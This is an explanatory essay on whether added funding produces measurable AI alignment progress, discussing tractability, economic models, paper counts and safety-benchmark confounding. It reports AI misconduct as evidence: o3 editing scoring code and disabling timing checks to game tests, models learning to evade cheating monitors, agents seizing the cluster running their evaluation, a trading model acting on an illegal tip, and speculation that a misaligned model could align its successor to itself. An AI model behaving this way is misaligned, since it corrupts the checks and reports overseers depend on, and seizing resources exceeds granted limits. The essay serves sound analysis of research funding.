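# Whether added spending buys measurable progress on AI alignment

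## What it means for money to buy progress on alignment

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it. It is part of AI safety, a wider field whose boundaries are disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the simplest definition of the field, which includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, but notes that researchers and institutions treat some of this work as marginal or as not AI safety at all. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reserves "alignment" for the technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behaviour compatible with human values even under worst-case conditions. Estimates put worldwide spending on AI safety research, including philanthropic grants and company safety teams, at about $9 million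 in 2017 and well over $100 million a year by 2022, and it has risen since. Funders, researchers and critics disagree about what the money has bought.

### A model that learned the wrong lesson

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a scoring program gives each one a number called the reward, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scorer can only measure a stand-in for the quality the developer wants, so training reinforces the stand-in.

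OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and "gremlin" rose by 52%. Staff traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI had built a reward to encourage that playful style, and it unintentionally encouraged mentions of goblins too. When staff compared answers to the same problems, the reward tended to favour those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit spread to ordinary conversation, apparently because training carried the style over and because OpenAI reused some model-written answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as training examples.

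The same mechanism can also lead models to cheat. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reports that models raised their scores on programming tasks by altering the scoring code or getting hold of the stored answers. In one task, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast program to run on a graphics chip. Its program instead searched for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan kept to the user's intention, it answered no every time. Instructions barely helped. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs, and in 14 of 20 after METR added a request not to reward hack. METR did not use its scores as training rewards, so the cheating is evidence of what earlier training had taught the model.

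### From a grant to a safer model

A funder who wants fewer misaligned models can pay for researchers and computing power. This spending lowers the risk of harm only if the research produces findings, other people confirm some of them, developers adopt some of the confirmed methods, and some of the adopted methods work.

Suppose a foundation gives a non-profit $4 million over two years to develop a training method that stops coding models from cheating on tests. If few people have the skills, the non-profit may recruit its team from another safety group, which then drops a similar project. The grant would then have moved researchers between organizations without increasing the total amount of alignment research.

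Suppose instead that the money does add a team, and the team finds that its method cuts cheating on its own fifty test tasks from 30% of runs to 2%. A second group then applies the method to a different company's model, with new tasks, and cheating stays at 30%, because the training had taught the first model only to avoid fifty particular tricks.

If the method holds up, a developer still has to use it. The developer may find that it makes training a fifth more expensive, makes the model worse at honest programming, or has arrived too late. A finding can come too late even for the company that made it. OpenAI found the cause of the goblin habit after GPT-5.5 had started training, so that model had the habit too, and staff resorted to adding a written instruction to Codex, the company's coding tool.

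Adoption does not guarantee a safer model either. One way to reduce cheating is to have a second model monitor the first and to penalise the first whenever the monitor catches it. METR warns that this also rewards cheating too subtle for the monitor to notice, and cites experiments in which strong training pressure led models to get around the monitor. The developer in the invented case could see recorded cheating fall almost to zero and still release a model that cheats as often as before but less visibly.

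In every version, the foundation has spent $4 million and the risk is unchanged. The failure is obvious from the accounts when a team never forms, but a project whose method no developer adopts still produces a published paper, citations and perhaps an award, so it could easily be mistaken for a success. A failed project may also leave something useful, such as trained staff, software or the knowledge that an idea does not work, but these reduce risk only if a later project builds on them.

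To use invented odds, the project might have an 80% chance of assembling a team that adds to the field, a 50% chance that the team then finds something, a 40% chance that the finding holds up elsewhere, a 30% chance that a developer adopts it and a 50% chance that the adopted method lowers risk. The chance that all five steps succeed is then 2.4%. Making the hiring certain raises the total only to 3%, while doubling the chance of adoption raises it to 4.8%. The value of extra money therefore depends heavily on which step it improves, and a larger research budget may do little for the step that most limits the total. Even a small chance of averting a very large harm can be worth $4 million.

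Some findings can be useful without a new training method. For example, a test that exposes a dangerous fault can lead a developer to delay a release, but someone still has to trust the test and act on it.

### What a further dollar achieves

Donors who compare causes use the term "tractability" for the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem, as defined in *Tractability*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum. It equals the percentage of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources. If 10% more spending solved a further 1% of a problem, its tractability would be 0.1. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calculates the benefit from one extra dollar by multiplying tractability by the benefit from each percent of the problem solved and by the percentage increase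 in resources that the dollar represents.

The marginal return is what the next dollar achieves, while the average return is all the results so far divided by all the money spent so far. The two can differ widely. A field that spent $100 million and got every useful result from the first $20 million has a respectable average return and a marginal return of zero. The marginal return can also exceed the average. If an experiment needs a minimum amount of computing power, money spent on it achieves nothing until there is enough to buy that minimum. A donor therefore cannot tell what to expect from a new grant by looking at a list of past successes or failures.

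A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. If S is the share solved and R the resources spent so far, then S = a + k ln R, where a and k are constants. The marginal return is k/R, which shrinks as spending grows, while tractability, the return per proportional increase in resources, stays at k. Going from $10 million to $20 million buys as much progress as going from $100 million to $200 million, so a dollar at the higher level achieves a tenth as much as a dollar at the lower one. The assumption is reasonable when a solution could as easily cost $10 million as $100 million or $1 billion.

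According to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, someone may prefer one problem to another because extra resources would solve far more of it, rather than because it is more important or neglected, only if they hold one of three views. These are that the favoured problem is unusually tractable, that returns depart sharply from the logarithmic pattern, or that the other problem has no feasible plan of attack. A strong sceptic of spending on alignment therefore has to hold one of them, and most doubts about that spending concern the third.

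### Fields without a paradigm

The tractability formula is hard to apply to alignment because there is no agreed definition of 1% of the problem. Writers on alignment often describe this by calling the field preparadigmatic, a term from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science works most of the time within a paradigm. In the narrower of his two uses of the word, a paradigm is a past achievement, such as Newton's mechanics, that a whole community accepts as its model of good research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways of solving them, and it is the standard by which researchers judge proposed solutions. A funder would most like to have the standard, because it allows two physicists who disagree about almost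 everything else to agree that a calculation is right.

Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools work from different theories and procedures and spend much of their effort arguing about fundamentals. They also compete for money, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*. Because they don't agree on which facts matter, all facts seem equally relevant, and the schools collect them without getting much closer to a solution. Kuhn saw something similar among behavioural scientists at a research centre in Stanford, where he began a year's stay in 1958. He was struck by how little they agreed on the basic problems and practices of their disciplines.

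It would follow that money can multiply activity in such a field without multiplying progress. But Kuhn thought such a field could mature if one school solved a shared problem so impressively that the others came over to it, and a grant could conceivably pay for that work. His history is also open to question. One of his leading examples was eighteenth-century electricity, with Benjamin Franklin's ideas as the turning point, but *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002) reports that historians now see those ideas as one stage in a long and gradual development. If that is right, a field can accumulate knowledge for decades without a paradigm arriving at any particular moment, and calling alignment "preparadigmatic" is a weaker criticism than it sounds. The label describes how far researchers agree, and they can test whether a particular method works even when they disagree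 about the field as a whole.

### Checking a result, and asking what would have happened anyway

A validated result is a finding that others have reproduced, or a method that someone has shown to work on a task it was not tuned for. The claim that advanced models cheat on tests meets this standard fairly well. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, in addition to the cheating METR had seen. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) introduced eight test settings, some involving programming and some not, and found that every frontier model it tested (the most capable general models of their time) exploited flaws in how tasks were specified. Several groups using different tasks have confirmed the problem, but a remedy would still need to be validated separately.

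Remedies are also harder to confirm. Navaie argues that alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure and in untested conditions, whereas ordinary AI research has to show that it can. A 99.9% success rate would satisfy most engineers, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% may be what matters. A model might also behave well because it is being tested.

Navaie examined ten alignment papers for signs of outside checking and found that none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is very small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from 0 to 27.8%, and only one person coded the papers. The measure is also harsh, because others have seldom had time to replicate a new paper's results before it is published. The result reflects how alignment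 papers present their evidence on publication much more than how many of their claims would survive a check.

A grant may fund a validated and widely adopted method yet have little counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it. If a company would have found the same method nine months later, the grant only made it available nine months sooner, though that may still be valuable. This matters especially when safety work is also profitable. METR observes that developers have some commercial reason to stop their models from cheating, because cheating annoys customers. A funder who pays for such work should expect some of it to replace work that a company would have paid for.

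Four questions test any claim that money bought progress on alignment: what went in, what came out, how was it checked, and would it have happened anyway? The answers can be uneven even for a small, well-described piece of work such as the goblin investigation. OpenAI put in staff time but does not give the cost. The investigation identified a cause and led to a correction to the training data and rewards, as well as new tools for auditing model behaviour. OpenAI checked the work itself by comparing scored answers and tracking how often the words appeared with and without the Nerdy instructions. It had good reason to investigate without a grant, because customers had complained and employees were seeing goblins in their own work.

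## The argument that more money would achieve little

Pessimists and optimists about alignment can both conclude that extra money would achieve little. Pessimists say the problem is too hard, or too poorly defined, for money to buy a solution. Optimists say existing methods will probably work, so more speculative research would add little. In the logarithmic formula S = a + k ln R, the pessimist thinks k is close to zero and the optimist thinks S is already close to one.

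The two views can't both be right, but a donor may give some weight to each. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 40% chance that no affordable budget would solve the problem, a 40% chance that companies will solve it anyway, and a 20% chance that the outcome depends on how much research people do. If doubling the budget would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points in the third case and by nothing in the other two, the expected reduction is one percentage point, which the donor may still think is worth the money.

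A different objection is that alignment research does harm. Stephen Casper, an AI policy researcher interviewed by Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, would like to halt work on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries about a handful of companies wielding very powerful AI, so he seems to fear that the research will succeed, whereas the argument about low returns is that more money would not make it succeed.

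### Too hard or too vague to buy

In February 2023, after Elon Musk asked what should be done about AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied on Twitter, "There are not simple ways to throw money at the problem." Yudkowsky was one of the first researchers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he thought the situation was already dire. But he added that he could think of things he would try, though they would not fit in one tweet. A well-informed funder might therefore still be able to buy some progress, even if there is no easy way to do so.

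The alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a fuller case. Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most of his colleagues to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, and calls their habit "streetlighting". His argument has roughly four premises:

1. Humanity's survival depends on solving a few hard problems in alignment.
2. Most of the people the field recruits cannot make headway on those problems.
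3. Funders cannot easily measure headway on them, so they reward tangible output, which easier problems supply.
4. Solving the easier problems does little to solve the hard ones.

If all four are true, most extra money pays for research that leaves the risk where it was.

Wentworth supports the claim about funders with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when its overseers cannot check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees no way to make progress on it, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides so that a person can judge between them. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, though its effect on humanity's survival is hard to measure. Over many grants, people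 like Alice leave and people like Bob fill the field. The same selection could happen inside a company. A chief executive who wants to win the race to build advanced AI, and who hears two theories of the danger, is likely to adopt the one that permits racing.

The mechanism is plausible, but Wentworth gives no data on which grants funders renewed, and he concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones. A funder could also weaken the effect by paying Alice to write up why her approach failed. Someone would still have to judge whether her explanation was good, and the field is short of grantmakers.

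On recruitment, Wentworth blames university clubs in the effective altruism movement, which in his view mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks that the hard problems require roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and that training can't replace years of study. But he reports meeting people that skilled, particularly at ILIAD, a theory conference, who see ways to approach the problems. He recommends recruiting more of them and giving them a community mostly separate from the existing field. Salaries and conferences cost money, so his argument, if right, is a reason for funders to spend differently.

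Wentworth's argument depends mostly on two claims that he takes as given: a few hard problems decide the outcome, and easier work barely helps with them. He says that arguing against every researcher's reasons would take hundreds of pages, and he links to other writing instead. He uses an invented researcher, Carol, to show how someone might come to avoid a hard problem. Carol notices that a capable model could tamper with the sensors that people use to check on it, which would hide the failure and spoil the training signal. She sees no way to start on that problem, turns to something easier, and then finds a reason for having done so, such as that her work will make near-term AI safe and that near-term AI will solve the rest. Carol may well have adopted this plan because it is comfortable, but her motive doesn't affect whether it would work, and several experienced researchers defend it.

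### What cancer research suggests

The most common reply is that a badly run field still produces more with more people. A commenter on a 2023 post by Wentworth asked how $100 billion a year could possibly produce less alignment progress than the field was then making. The commenter said that cancer research is full of waste but still achieves far more than 300 perfectly coordinated people would.

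A sceptic in the exchange used the example of cancer research to argue the opposite. Cancer drugs fail clinical trials more often than drugs for other diseases, and the sceptic thought a tenfold cut in funding might just remove the weaker projects and leave the benefits about the same. A large increase in funding might even make a field worse. If people doing useless work become 90% of researchers, they set the standards, review the papers and eventually decide who gets the grants. Some of the new projects might also present gains in general capability as gains in safety, which is called safetywashing. Cancer research has made steady progress anyway because a trial eventually shows whether a drug works, but alignment has no equivalent test for the systems that worry people most.

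Others in the discussion pointed out that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, and that machine learning is a huge field that draws heavily on public money and still advances. Machine learning has quick experimental feedback, and so do parts of alignment. The sceptic answered that the most dangerous failures are those with poor feedback, because people can foresee the others and fix them without special research.

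The sceptic's own estimate was less bleak than the argument might suggest. Leaving aside the possibility that the money would speed up AI capabilities, which the sceptic thought would make the overall effect negative, it put the benefit at least ten times lower than if results grew in proportion to spending. If spending rose a thousandfold, from $100 million to $100 billion, useful output could still rise by as much as a hundredfold. That would be a large amount of research, though a poor return per dollar. The cancer comparison is therefore much better evidence that waste grows with the budget than that progress stops.

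### Easy enough already

In December 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported both changes of mind in March 2026. An earlier bonus edition of the Alignment Newsletter summarised conversations with four researchers who held a similar view, expecting developers to solve AI safety "by default".

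Garriga-Alonso, in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, sets out his reasons, and he has added to them in debate with other researchers. They amount to another four premises:

1. Models learn human values from human writing, and a modest amount of further training makes them act on those values.
2. Developers can learn from their mistakes, because no single new model will be powerful enough to make a mistake fatal.
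3. An aligned model can help people supervise a slightly more capable successor.
4. Companies will do this work at roughly the present level of investment.

The evidence on whether models act on good values is mixed. Garriga-Alonso cites an experiment by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. A model acting as a stock trader under heavy pressure to make money received an illegal tip about a merger and bought the shares. The rate of misbehaviour fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100% when they encouraged it. He concludes that the model had been trying to do what its managers wanted. But in METR's programming tests, asking o3 not to cheat barely helped. Clear instructions seem to work well when a model has misread the user, but not when training has rewarded the misconduct.

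Dalrymple's optimism also rests on what models have learned. Vendrov reports in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that Dalrymple thinks models are grasping a "natural abstraction of the Good", and that the best of them would become more good if they improved themselves. Vendrov finds this change of mind strange. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue about his views, Dalrymple clarified that he now thinks language models scaled up to superintelligence would be unlikely to kill everyone. He is predicting how systems that do not exist would behave, based on the behaviour of weaker ones.

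Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disputes the claim that mistakes will stay recoverable. He agrees that a single new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world. But he argues that developers will probably use each model to help design the next, and that a misaligned model could quietly align its successor to itself. The mistake would then persist into more capable systems without any dramatic failure that would alert people to it.

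Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for supervising AI models with earlier models had worked better than he expected. He also said that people had put less effort into developing these methods than he had hoped, which suggests room for useful spending. But he expects many methods to start failing once models are much more capable than the people and systems checking them. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the present work as alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

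Events since March have weakened the optimists' case. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He adds that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly, and that developers have no reliable fix yet. His main example is an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano says the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that they did not aim to take over completely and did not treat humans as obstacles. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He said researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though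 he judged the risk from current models to be low.

Garriga-Alonso's conclusion about money was narrower than the title of his essay. He wrote that alignment would be "in terrible shape" if everyone quit, and that researchers at Anthropic should carry on while others found something else to do. He therefore thinks the average return has been high and the marginal return outside the companies is low. That view depends on companies continuing to invest and the problem staying about as hard as it is now. The 5% chance of extinction that Dalrymple estimates is also an enormous risk, so anyone who accepts that figure and still opposes further spending has to believe that the spending would hardly reduce the risk.

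### Smooth returns and thresholds

How much progress an extra dollar buys depends on how progress scales with spending. Nobody has measured this relationship for alignment, so the figures here are invented. If progress grows logarithmically with spending, an extra dollar buys a tenth as much at $1 billion a year as at $100 million, but each doubling of annual spending still solves another 10% of the problem.

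The tenfold fall matters to a donor with a fixed sum, but a government deciding whether to double a budget has more reason to consider that doubling still produces progress. Neither figure supports the claim that more money achieves nothing, which on this curve would require k to be close to zero at every level of spending.

Researchers make little progress on some problems until they have enough people, equipment and prior results. A simple curve with this shape is S = R⁴/(R⁴ + 800⁴), where S is the share of the problem solved and R is annual spending in millions of dollars. On this curve, spending $800 million a year solves half the problem.

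| Annual spending | Share solved, logarithmic curve | Share solved, threshold curve |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | 0.02% |
| $200 million | 20% | 0.4% |
| $400 million | 30% | 6% |
| $800 million | 40% | 50% |
| $1.6 billion | 50% | 94% |
| $3.2 billion | 60% | 99.6% |

On the threshold curve, the doubling from $100 million to $200 million looks like a waste, while the doubling from $400 million to $800 million solves 44% of the problem. Years of spending with few results could therefore mean either that the problem is hopeless or that the world has spent too little on it. This gives defenders of spending only limited support, because they could use the same argument to excuse any failure at any budget. They need some independent reason to think that a threshold exists and is within reach, such as partial results that later work can build on.

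A threshold also changes what a single donor can achieve. Suppose a solution needs $5 billion and the field spends $500 million a year. An extra $50 million would bring the solution forward by about five weeks. That could matter a great deal if dangerous systems would otherwise arrive first, but very little if they are decades away or already here.

If the amount needed to solve alignment is uncertain, the expected return on spending is still roughly logarithmic. If a solution would cost between $10 million and $100 billion, with the cost equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, the range contains about 13 doublings, and each has roughly a 7.5% chance of reaching the required amount. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that no amount would be enough would halve that to about 3.8%. If the danger is large enough, even a 3.8% chance could justify another doubling.

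Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a related case, with computing power in place of money. A regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and limits how long an AI company may delay its models. By the end of the period, the risk without protection is about 57 times the cap, so safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a company that devoted all its computing power to safety would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months it has. If research is less than 0.57 times as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both limits. That threshold comes from the regulator's cap, and research that failed to meet the cap would still leave the world safer than doing nothing.

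### What Jones's model assumes

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins with the $10 million that American agencies typically assign to a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. His figures cover all spending to reduce existential risk from AI, including the risk that someone uses it to design a virus, so alignment research would be only part of the total.

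In the model, a person divides income between consumption and x, the amount spent on reducing a risk that arrives once, after T years. The chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk after ten years, half of it removable. He sets α through a more intuitive number, ξ, which is the share of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending an entire year's GDP. His baseline for ξ is 0.5.

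The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. Jones calls the value of eliminating all the removable risk the willingness to pay, or WTP, and at baseline it is about 60% of a year's GDP. When the amounts are small, the best share of GDP to spend is approximately WTP − 1/(ξT). The best amount is zero if ξ × T × WTP is less than 1. At baseline that product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the full solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer changes sharply with ξ:

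| ξ | Best annual spending, share of GDP | Extinction risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.00% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |

The recommended share falls again at the top of the range because, when spending is very effective, a smaller amount removes most of the avoidable risk. With the other baseline values unchanged, the recommended share drops to zero once ξ is below about 0.15. When Jones counts one future generation the size of the present population, and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the value at stake triples, the recommended share rises from 15.8% to 29.5%, and the cut-off for ξ falls to about 0.05. If ξ is zero, the model recommends no spending however highly future lives are valued, because it multiplies the value of the lives by the effectiveness of the spending.

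Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in about a third of the simulations. In an interview for Stanford's business school, he said that "the right number is way bigger than anything we’re spending now" (Gilson, 2026). But the simulations draw ξ uniformly from 0 to 0.99, so only about 15% of them use a value below 0.15, the range where a sceptic of alignment spending would put most of the probability. The formula for δ(x) also makes the first dollar the most effective, which excludes a threshold by assumption.

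The March 2025 draft of the model seems to understate the cost as well. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years' GDP, yet Jones values removing all the removable risk at only 0.6 years' GDP. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. Counting all ten removes T from the test, which becomes ξ × WTP. At baseline that is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero. A starting risk of 5%, the lower of the two median answers in the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, would raise it to 1.5 and make some spending worthwhile again. With this correction, very large budgets are justified only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in his baseline. The risk is also uncertain, and *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026)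 objects that such estimates do not come from any validated model or method.

Jones does not measure ξ, and neither do other economic models. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, even on very low estimates of the danger, and they conclude that the world invests far too little in alignment research. Their calculation compares a risky future with one in which the payment has removed the risk completely, so it shows what safety would be worth but assumes that money can buy it.

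Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), he calculates that moving computing power from customers to safety research early on would cut the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Those results depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how productive the research would be. The available measurements concern particular faults in particular models. Garriga-Alonso, for instance, cites an experiment in which Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a lie detector during training to reduce a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Converting such a result into a value for ξ would require knowing how much less likely a catastrophe becomes when a model lies less often in one test, which nobody has established.

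## Paper counts and benchmark scores as measures of progress

Nobody has measured how much research lowers the chance of catastrophe, so defenders of alignment spending often point to things they can count. Papers and researchers are the easiest to count, and the numbers of both have risen steeply since 2020. Scores on safety tests come closer to measuring results, but they can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research.

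### More papers and more people

The newest count of papers, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify them by title and abstract, separating AI safety from neighbouring subjects such as fairness and truthfulness. The number of safety papers rose from 26 in 2020 to 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.7% to 8.3%. Over the whole period, 657 of the 2,328 safety papers were about interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), the largest subject, and nine were about control (finding ways to use a model safely even if it is misaligned).

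The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, counts far more papers. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, with annual output up 312%. The total is so high because ETO's definition, given in *How we define AI safety*, covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects, including work on explainability, bias and noisy data. A paper on whether a car's camera works in fog could qualify. Safety still made up only about 2% of AI research, which was also growing quickly. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles about large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024.

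*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the usual source for headcounts, estimates that the field grew from 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while people in policy, governance and advocacy went from 100 to 500, so more than half of the growth was in jobs that do not produce alignment methods. McAleese listed organisations and estimated their staff from their websites. The list has some obvious faults, such as including Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. An academic safety researcher commented that the analysis measures employment at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and misses many people who work elsewhere.

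Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses a narrower definition, covering technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. Yet it lists more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense" on iterative alignment (adjusting a model by optimising its outputs). That is most of McAleese's technical total in one category. The difference probably comes from the company teams that turn a raw model into a usable product. Counting them as alignment researchers makes estimates of the field's size and spending much higher. Smaller categories are also hard to count. The review's website gives a range of 2 to 20 workers for weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

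The main problem with counting papers, even accurately, is that each paper adds one to the total whatever it finds. Suppose one team discovers a new way for models to deceive their users, a second proposes a remedy, and a third shows that the remedy fails. The field has learned something, but models can still deceive users in that way, and the count would have risen by the same three papers if the remedy had worked. Arb Research's reviewers say that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", which is what Wentworth would expect a field to produce if it were avoiding the hard problems.

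The growth is also hard to credit to safety budgets. In 2019, five of the nine conference papers on safety had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the analysts could retrieve (16%) had one. They think they missed about a tenth of the links, but including those would barely raise the share. Early grants may have made the subject respectable enough for other researchers to join in. But language models also became far more important over those years, and many researchers would have studied their faults anyway. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) had already reported a marked rise in publications from 2015, before most of the money arrived.

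### Extracting one capability score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by a group based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, set out to measure how much room benchmarks leave for safetywashing. It asked whether a better score on a safety benchmark shows more than that the model is better in general.

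They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of ordinary ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. This gave them a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. A model's capability score is that sum:

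c = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

where each z is the model's rescaled result on one test and each w is the weight of that test. The single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. It ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they scored the same models on each safety benchmark, turning the scale round where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

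ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the gap between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If five models come in the same order on both lists except that the third and fourth swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9.

The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.82. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low.

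| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, also used in research on supervision | 0.78 |
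| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attack text | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks in the study were closely tied to capability. Tests of knowledge tended to be, while tests of behavior mostly were not. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but were also more sycophantic. The study warns against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, has some questions that give too little information to answer and others that supply the missing facts. Scores on the ambiguous questions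 correlated with capability at −0.37, while scores on the unambiguous ones correlated at 0.77, because those are close to ordinary reading comprehension. The BBQ paper had presented the unambiguous questions as a point of comparison, but Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety measure.

The scoring rule can affect a benchmark result as much as the questions do. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is justified, adds together two quantities. One is how far the stated confidence departs from the true rate of success, and the other shrinks as answers become more accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no confidence error, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.05² + 0.95 × 0.05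 = 0.05. Across chat models, the ranking by Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with 0.20 when only the error in confidence was measured.

### A safety score that rises by itself

Suppose a company has an honesty test of 1,000 questions, each with four possible answers and worded to suggest that the user believes a particular false one. The company's first model can answer 500 of the questions correctly, but on 10% of those it agrees with the user's false answer instead. It guesses on the other 500 and gets a quarter right. Its score is 450 + 125 = 575, or 57.5%.

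The next model is larger, but nobody has done anything to make it more honest. It knows 900 of the answers, still misreports 10% of them, and guesses on the remaining 100. It scores 810 + 25 = 835, or 83.5%. Because it knows more and misreports at the same rate, it now gives 90 answers it knows to be false, up from 50. The company could still announce that honesty has improved by 26 percentage points.

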